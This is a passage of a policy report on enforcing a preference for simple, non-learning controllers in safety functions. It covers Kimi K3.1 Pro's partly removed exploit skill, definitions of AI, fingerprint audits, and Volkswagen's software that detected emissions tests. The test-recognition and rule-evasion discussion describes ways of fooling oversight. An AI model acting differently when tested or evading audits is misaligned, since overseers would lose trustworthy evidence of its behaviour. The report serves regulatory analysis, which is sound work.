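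Falling prices add to the pressure. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Estimates vary with the test and the level of performance, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier ones that range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year. A model that sets the pump's flow once a minute makes 525,600 decisions a year, which would cost $5,256 at 1 cent each. After two years of 13-fold falls, they would cost about $31, less than an engineer's visit. The company might not need an outside supplier either. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the most capable models.

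Large models used to be too expensive for small jobs, so owners followed a minimum-capability rule without any law requiring it. That price barrier is disappearing, and many owners will choose a general model because they already have one and can set it up in ordinary language.

But cheap general models also make narrow controllers cheaper to build. A model that can run the pump for $31 a year can probably write and tune a two-gain controller once, for much less, and then has no role while the pump runs. The cost of evidence doesn't fall as fast, because a reliability claim requires the same number of failure-free hours however little each decision costs.

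### Can developers remove a capability?

A regulator might hope to compromise by having the supplier start with a general model and remove whatever the job doesn't need. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in October 2026, is a good test of this because Moonshot measured the model with and without the removal.

Kimi is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it, and Moonshot did not want to give the public a stronger hacking tool. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody had set out to train the model to hack. The skill came from security-related material in the general training data and from security exercises in a later training stage that rewarded the model for completing tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

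The company then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux operating system. It gave the model the source code, the finished program, a short hint and up to three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code.

| Model | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

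The removal roughly doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new training had raised the score by 57.2 percentage points, and the removal reversed only 9.5 points of that gain, about a sixth. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured a score of 85.7% for a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, so the trimmed model is only slightly weaker at this than a competitor.

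Finding a flaw in a program requires the same understanding of code as fixing one, which probably explains why so much of the skill survived. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes joint training across hundreds of fields and reports gains in every one. A developer who trains a model this broadly can't expect to keep it from learning one ability just by omitting the exercises that teach it directly.

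The earlier Kimi K3 offers some evidence the other way, since it did well on general tests but badly at exploiting flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a reason, which depends on an American official's accusation that Moonshot trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's models. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with attacks, so those outputs would have contained few examples of them. If so, missing data kept one skill low in a capable model, although the next version still gained that skill.

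A skill is also hard to remove permanently from an open-weight model. Anyone with the weights and suitable data can train it back in, and Moonshot can't recall downloaded copies.

Moonshot was trying to prevent misuse by strangers, who pose less risk to a company that runs a model on its own closed network. The result still matters for a minimum-capability rule. Regulators don't need a test to know that a 275-parameter network that controls a drone can't hack a computer. They can only judge a trimmed general model by testing it, and an 81% score after a deliberate effort gives little reason to assume that trimming worked. Where a job really needs a general model, limiting what it can access offers more protection than trying to remove particular capabilities.

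### Four forms of rule

Legislators who accept some of the case for simpler systems still have to decide how strongly the law should favor them. They could ban general systems from a function. They could presume that a simpler system is good enough unless the applicant proves otherwise with evidence. They could let the applicant choose the system but require a written justification. Or they could set a performance standard and ignore how the system works.

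An invented example shows where these rules differ. The law requires a railway obstacle detector to miss no more than one obstacle in 500, and the supplier stages 30,000 encounters with obstacles. A narrow detector misses 30. If a general model misses six, the difference is far too large to be luck, but if it misses 25, luck could easily explain the difference.

| Rule | What the applicant must show | General model misses 6 | General model misses 25 |
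|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Nothing; general models are excluded | Narrow only | Narrow only |
| Rebuttable presumption | That the general model does the job better | General allowed | Narrow only |
| Duty to justify | Reasons for the choice, with the comparison | General allowed | General allowed, if the reasons are sound |
| Performance standard alone | No more than 60 misses | Either | Either |

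A ban is the easiest rule to understand, but in the first version of the trial it causes 24 missed obstacles in every 30,000 encounters. It suits functions such as the float switch, where a general model would add no benefit and a ban avoids arguments about whether to allow one.

A performance standard works well in the obstacle trial, where misses are common enough to count, but less well when the test leaves out the dangerous conditions. A frozen language model might pass every simulated flood that SIL 4 requires of the float switch, but those trials would contain only ordinary readings, without any misleading maintenance notes. A general system shows its extra abilities mainly when it receives unexpected input, so testing it only on the job can miss the hazard that a minimum-capability rule is meant to remove.

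A presumption in favour of the simpler system and a duty to justify the choice of system differ only when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is for rare and serious failures. In those cases, the presumption favours the simpler system, while the duty to justify favours the applicant's choice. Rudin considers versions of both for decisions about people. Her stronger proposal would forbid an opaque model wherever an interpretable one performs equally well, and her weaker one would only require organisations to report how well interpretable models perform.

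Other fields of law have similar rules. The European Union's directive on carcinogens at work requires employers to replace a carcinogen with something less dangerous as far as technically possible, even if they could protect workers with ventilation and masks. New Jersey requires certain chemical plants to review inherently safer technology and explain in writing why they reject an option, but leaves the decision to the plant. The rail software standard EN 50716 is between the two, since developers may justify using a trained model but an independent assessor may reject their reasons.

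A duty to justify can turn into paperwork, because a supplier will always find a reason to prefer its own product. But it also forces somebody to build or buy the simple alternative and measure it. Without that measurement, the water company can't tell whether its language model controls the pump better than a controller with two fixed settings would. A presumption in favour of the simpler system also makes the supplier bear the consequences if the comparison is missing or ambiguous. That is reasonable for a system above a hospital ward, but harder to defend for one in a field, where a mistake costs the company some money and spills water on the grass.

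## Could a regulator enforce a preference for simpler systems?

A regulator can enforce a preference for simpler controllers only if someone can tell which controllers are simple and whether the one running at a waterworks is still the one the regulator approved. Checking that software hasn't changed is mostly a solved technical problem. Defining "simple" or "non-learning" is harder, and official definitions of AI are a poor place to start.

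CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the nine cyber-security agencies' guidance for plant owners, takes its definition of AI from American law. The definition covers systems that use machine and human inputs to make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The tank's two-gain controller arguably qualifies. The agencies also classify ladder logic, a traditional way of programming plant controllers, and some emergency shutdown systems as AI without machine learning. A law that kept "AI" in this sense out of safety functions would ban some of the equipment that legislators wanted owners to keep.

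The EU's definition of AI is narrower. *Are We Regulating the Right Digital Systems?* (Bello y Villarino, Weatherall and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 163 automated systems that government agencies in New South Wales were using or developing. Of the systems that counted as high-risk under the state's own framework, three-fifths fell outside the EU definition. These systems help to make administrative decisions, so we can infer little about pumps from that proportion. It is more instructive that the researchers had only brief descriptions of each system and found the state's looser definition of AI impossible to apply. An inspector with a supplier's brochure would be in the same position. The researchers also point out that officials who classify a system as AI create extra work and scrutiny for themselves, which gives them a reason to avoid doing so.

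Nor does the EU definition separate frozen models from learning ones. It covers systems that "may" adapt after deployment, so adapting is not essential.

### Three definitions and three controllers

A regulator could instead define the systems it wants to restrict as those that use machine learning, those that change their parameters in service, or those that change their behaviour without review. Three versions of the tank controller show how these definitions differ. The first is a self-tuning regulator, which corrects its estimate of the drain, k, every minute, as in the limescale example. The second is a neural network that the supplier retrains every Sunday and keeps frozen between updates. The third is a language-model agent that has frozen parameters but keeps notes on what it has done.

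| Definition | Self-tuning regulator | Network retrained weekly | Agent with a growing memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses machine learning | Unclear: engineers chose the equation, but it estimates k from data | Caught | Caught |
| Changes its parameters in service | Caught | Missed, because each version is frozen while it runs | Missed |
| Changes its behaviour without review | Missed if the regulator reviewed the range of k | Caught, unless somebody reviews each version | Caught, unless somebody reviews each note |

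The definition based on parameters sounds the most precise but works worst, because it covers only the one of the three controllers that can change least. The definition based on machine learning amounts to a rule against learned parts.

The definition based on review comes closest to what regulators worry about, but its two main terms are vague. "Behaviour" could include the effect of the plain two-gain controller's accumulated error, and "review" could include an engineer approving the network every Sunday without examining it.

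Legislators could avoid the word "behaviour" by regulating what the controller stores. The supplier would list every stored item that can affect the output and mark each one as fixed or bounded. Fixed items could change only with the regulator's approval, while bounded items could change within set limits, provided the supplier had shown that the controller is safe across the whole range.

The gains would be fixed, and the accumulated error and k would be bounded. The weekly network's weights would also be fixed, so each Sunday's version would need approval unless it followed a plan approved in advance, as the FDA allows for medical devices. The agent would fail until its owner froze its memory, and a network that keeps learning would fail unless its developers could prove that its output stays within a limit.

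This test concerns change, but a minimum-capability rule also needs a measure of generality. Size is a crude one. A language model with 8 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 4 gigabytes, so it won't fit in a pump controller with 16 megabytes of memory. A 275-parameter network takes up only about a kilobyte, and an inspector who saw only the stored numbers might mistake it for a table of gains. A memory limit can therefore exclude large general models from a device, but not small learned parts. The limit also fails if the device can query a model over the internet, so the regulator would have to restrict connections too.

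### Ways of checking

Several methods can show whether a controller matches its approval, and each has a gap that another can partly fill.

| Method | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Type approval, in which a regulator examines one example and then allows identical copies | The design met the requirements on that date | Later changes |
| Cryptographic fingerprint | The stored file is identical to the approved one | Faults in the approved file |
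| Signed update | The update came from whoever holds the supplier's secret key | A bad update from the supplier |
| Change log | What changed, when, and who changed it | A false description |
| Software component list | Which packages the supplier declares, including those for machine learning | Undeclared packages, and weights written into ordinary code |
| Inspection | What is running at one site on one day | Every other site |
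| Incident reports | How often things go visibly wrong | Harm that nobody connects with the controller |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that a standard program computes from a file. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and under current standards there is no known practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. A regulator can publish the fingerprint without revealing the supplier's code. The method works as well for a frozen neural network as for a controller with two gains, so once the regulator has approved a file, a ban on learning in service is no harder to check than a ban on learned parts.

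A regulator could enforce prior approval by requiring the controller to accept only updates signed by both the supplier and the regulator. Nobody could then install an unapproved version by the normal route. But urgent security repairs would have to wait for an official, so the law would need an emergency exception, perhaps allowing the supplier to install a repair at once and submit it to the regulator within three days.

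### Auditing a pump controller

Suppose the law bans learned parts from the controller of the tank above the hospital ward. In January the supplier applies for approval of version 1.0. The regulator's engineers read the short code, test the controller on a bench, and record its stored items and connections. In March the supplier repairs a fault in the display and submits version 1.1. The engineers compare the two versions, confirm that the control rule is unchanged, and add the new version's fingerprint to a public register.

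An inspector arrives unannounced in September. The controller's screen shows "1.1", but she doesn't rely on it because the program she is examining produces that number. While the company's staff fill the tank by hand, she copies the controller's memory and computes the fingerprint on her own computer.

| Item | On the register | Found at the site |
|---|---|---|
| Control program | Fingerprint begins 9f2c | Begins 41ab |
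| Gains Kp and Ki | 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.6 and 0.2 |
| Accumulated error | Between 0 and 5 | 3.5 |
| Target level | Between 1.5 and 2.2 metres | 2 metres |
| Outgoing connections | None | One, to the supplier |

The change log shows a remote update on 12 August, described as "energy improvements". The supplier's component list for that version includes a machine-learning package, and the memory contains a new 40-kilobyte file.

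She still has to find out whether the file affects the pump, so she sets the accumulated error to zero and feeds the controller simulated levels of 1.00, 1.30 and 1.49 metres, a minute apart. The two-gain equation gives flows of 0.80, 0.76 and 0.75 cubic metres a minute. The controller outputs 0.80, 0.76 and 0.66, so something other than the equation is influencing the flow.

The inspector orders the company to reinstall version 1.1 from its own copy and close the connection. The company's managers did not know about the update, because their contract lets the supplier make changes remotely. The regulator therefore pursues the supplier and asks it for a list of every other site that received the update.

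A few inspections are enough to catch this kind of change. If a regulator visits n randomly chosen sites and a share s of all sites has unapproved software, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

A regulator that inspects 50 of 2,000 sites at random each year is almost certain to find an update that has reached 30% of the sites. The chance falls to 64% if the update has reached 2% of sites, and to 2.5% if one operator has altered one controller. Random inspection is therefore a good way to detect a supplier's update, but it will probably miss a change made by a single operator.

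### Software that recognised the test

This audit works only if the controller behaves normally while the inspector tests it. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States that behaved differently when tested, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tests cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reports that Volkswagen's software recognised a test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The car ran its emission controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where it emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

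Fingerprints would not have exposed this, because the software was in the cars from the start, so the approved file would have contained it. A change log would not have helped either. In 2014 Volkswagen's engineers used a software update to make the cars better at recognising a test, and the company told regulators that the update dealt with durability and emissions problems.

*EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) explains why official checks missed Volkswagen's cheating. Manufacturers ran most tests of cars already on the road, and the EPA tested only a few dozen vehicles a year. Neither found a problem. European governments, which relied more on testing before sale, also missed it. Testing more cars in the same way would not have helped. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for a non-profit research group, discovered the discrepancy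 between test and road emissions by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. Volkswagen then gave regulators false explanations for more than 18 months.

Volkswagen pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, about $7,300 for each car, on top of earlier settlements worth $15.7 billion. It also had to test its cars on the road with portable equipment like the researchers'. But severe penalties may not deter a company that expects not to be caught. Yacobucci notes that the EPA had been finding such "defeat devices" since the 1970s and had accused Volkswagen of using one in 1973. In 1998 Honda paid $267 million to settle a similar case.

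The pump inspector can apply the same lesson with little effort. She should choose levels that the supplier can't predict, and compare the controller's past flows with records from a separate gauge. She also has an advantage over the EPA, because a hidden test mode would be easy to spot in a program of a few dozen lines. Simplicity helps a regulator enforce the rules as well as judge safety, which is a reason to prefer it regardless of how often learned controllers fail.

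### Rules for updating cars

Some of the most developed rules for software changes now apply to cars. Glama's copy of the 2021 *UN Regulation No. 156* defines software as digital data and instructions, which would include a network's weights. It counts any new version that changes configuration parameters as an update.

The regulation requires a manufacturer to have an approved system for managing updates. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can check compliance at any time and withdraw the certificate. For each update, the manufacturer must assess whether it adds, alters or enables functions compared with the approved car. The manufacturer must also keep a register of software versions with data such as digital fingerprints, and make an identification number or version number readable through the car's diagnostic port. If a wireless update fails, the car must be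 able to restore the old version or enter a safe state. Much of this would apply directly to pumps.

*Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, describes the regulation as audit-based. Officials examine the manufacturer's management system and interview its staff. This saves them from examining every update, but the manufacturer decides which updates matter, and Volkswagen's 2014 update shows how much can depend on that decision. The identification number has to change only if an update leads to a new or extended approval, so an inspector who read only that number would miss any update the manufacturer had called minor.

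The regulation also seems to have a gap for systems that learn. It defines an update as a "package" used to upgrade software, but a network that adjusted its own weights while driving would change without receiving such a package.

Outcomes are clearer for the companion rule on cyber-security, Regulation 155. Hogg (2024) reports in *Volkswagen and Porsche are killing old models* that Volkswagen dropped its Up car and a version of its Transporter van in Europe because adapting older designs would have cost too much. Porsche withdrew its 718 sports cars from the EU but kept selling them in Britain, according to Autocar's *Cybersecurity regulations*. Manufacturers evidently expected the EU to enforce the rule, but these withdrawals don't show how much safer it made anyone.

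China goes further and requires permission for some updates. CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*, a law firm's summary, describes a notice of February 2025 that sorts wireless updates into four classes:

- An update that leaves the car's main technical parameters unchanged needs only a filing.
- An update that changes those parameters needs a permit first.
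- An update to autonomous driving functions also needs a permit.
- An update that repairs a defect must follow the recall rules, and the manufacturer must stop making and selling the defective cars.

One aim is to stop manufacturers from repairing defects in secret. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7 cars in September 2025 because their assisted-driving feature might give too little warning in extreme situations. Xiaomi made the repair through a wireless update. This was the model's second software fix under the recall rules, so the public learned of two faults that the company might otherwise have corrected without telling anyone.

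The notice sets no penalties. Under China's existing recall rules, a manufacturer that persistently fails to cooperate with a defect investigation can be fined up to 1 million yuan, which would be less than 9 yuan for each car in Xiaomi's recall. The authorities can also confiscate illegal gains and, in severe cases, revoke a licence. These penalties should worry a manufacturer much more than the fine.

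### Ways round a rule

The easiest way for a supplier to avoid a rule is to rename the product. A supplier can sell a trained network as an "optimiser" or a "statistical model", and if the rule defines its scope by the word "AI", there may be real disagreement about whether it applies. For a rule that limits how a controller can change, a list of fixed and bounded items makes the name irrelevant. For a rule against learned parts, the regulator still has to find out where the numbers came from, and the best evidence is the supplier's design records. If nobody can show the calculation that produced a table of gains, the regulator can reasonably assume that the gains were learned.

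A supplier could more subtly evade a requirement for non-learning controllers by installing a network newly trained offline every night and truthfully describing each one as frozen. To prevent this, the rule has to count any replacement of weights as a change, wherever the training took place, and require approval for each version. A minimum period between versions would also give each one time to build up an operating record.

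A supplier's remote update can add AI to a controller that had none when the owner bought it, as in the audit. Owners can insist on contracts that forbid updates without their consent, but a small water company has little bargaining power against a large supplier. A legal duty on the supplier is more realistic, together with a controller that physically can't accept an update until somebody on site turns a key.

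Regulators can do least about an operator who follows a chatbot's advice. Suppose the night operator describes the tank to a language model on a phone, and the model recommends raising the target from 2 to 2.45 metres to save electricity in the morning. The operator types in the new target. The fingerprint still matches, and the log correctly records a human decision. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely too much on AI can overlook safety information that the AI missed, but inspecting the controller would not reveal that reliance.

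Limits on the values anyone can enter would work better than a ban on asking chatbots for advice, which would be almost impossible to police. In the audit, the approved range for the target ended at 2.2 metres, so the controller would reject 2.45 whether it came from a chatbot, a manager or a typing error. Limits don't protect against bad advice within the range, or against an operator who postpones a test of the float switch because a model recommended it. The regulator can only require a named person to give reasons for such decisions and take responsibility for them.

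### Authority, staff and cost

Aviation, rail and medical regulators already approve products and control later changes, so they could add a rule about learning without creating a new approval process. Water regulators mostly lack such a process for controllers, and new requirements can exceed their legal powers. In March 2023 the EPA, which oversees American drinking water, told states to assess cyber-security during regular inspections of public water systems. Three states sued, a federal appeals court suspended the requirement, and the EPA withdrew it in October. An agency that wanted to inspect pump controllers for learned parts would probably need explicit legislation.

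The regulator would also need inspectors. One inspector making 50 visits a year would take 40 years to visit 2,000 sites. Much of the work needs little expertise, since people can learn to compare two fingerprints in a few minutes, but judging whether an unfamiliar file is a neural network, or whether a bounded range is safe, takes a specialist. A regulator could employ a few specialists centrally to examine designs, and send generalists to check that sites still match them.

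Approval costs depend heavily on how many sites share a version. Suppose approving one version costs £20,000.

| Controller | Approvals a year | Cost per site |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed version at 2,000 sites | 1 | £10 |
| One network, retrained weekly, at 2,000 sites | 52 | £520 |
| A separate network for each site, retrained weekly | 52 for each site | £1.04 million |

The adaptive controller in the earlier example saved £2,000 a year. Approval would cost a quarter of that for the shared network, and would rule out the separate networks unless the regulator approved the retraining method instead of each retrained network. A small company that had its own engineer write a fixed controller would pay the full £20,000 for one site, so a rule meant to favour simplicity could push it towards a large supplier's standard product. Regulators could avoid this by publishing a few approved designs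 that anyone may copy.

Equipment already in place needs different treatment, because some old controllers can't check a signature or let an inspector read their memory, and replacing them all at once would be expensive and risky. China gave car manufacturers just over three months to file extra technical data on models it had already admitted, which is much easier than redesigning them. A water regulator could likewise begin by recording what each site has. A fingerprint of the software taken on the first visit lets the next inspector see whether it has changed, though it doesn't show that the software is safe. Where the memory is unreadable, a numbered seal on the programming port is a cheap substitute.

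Differences between countries make enforcement harder. If one country bans learned parts and its neighbour doesn't, a supplier may sell two versions, as Porsche in effect did with its range, or leave the smaller market. Regulators could save work by accepting each other's certificates, but they don't always trust them. At a UN meeting on vehicle rules in September 2025, several delegations opposed automatic recognition of other countries' certificates for management systems, according to minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs. Fingerprints are easier to share because a regulator can compare them without trusting anybody's judgement.

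### Which rules are enforceable now

| Rule | Enforceable now? |
|---|---|
| No unapproved change to the software of a safety function | Yes, wherever a regulator has power to approve and inspect |
| No learned parts in a simple safety function | Yes, if engineers review the code and design records at approval |
| No learning in service in the main controller | Yes for weights; for agents, only if the rule also freezes instructions, documents and memory |
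| Bounded adaptation only | Yes where the few changing numbers have a physical meaning; otherwise only with a proof about the output |
| The least general system that can do the job | Partly: at approval, when the applicant can compare alternatives, but not by inspection |
| No reliance on AI advice by operators | No |

The "yes" answers apply to suppliers that may cut corners but don't set out to deceive. If a supplier is determined to cheat, fingerprints and registers mainly preserve evidence for a later prosecution, and the regulator must rely on unpredictable tests and independent measurements to discover the cheating.

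A rule requiring the least general system is harder to enforce because it requires comparing systems. An inspector at the pump can check that the installed controller matches the register, but not whether a simpler one would have worked as well. That comparison has to happen before approval, and a presumption in favour of the simpler system would leave most of the work to the applicant. The regulator would still need enough expertise to notice when an applicant had deliberately tuned the simple controller badly.
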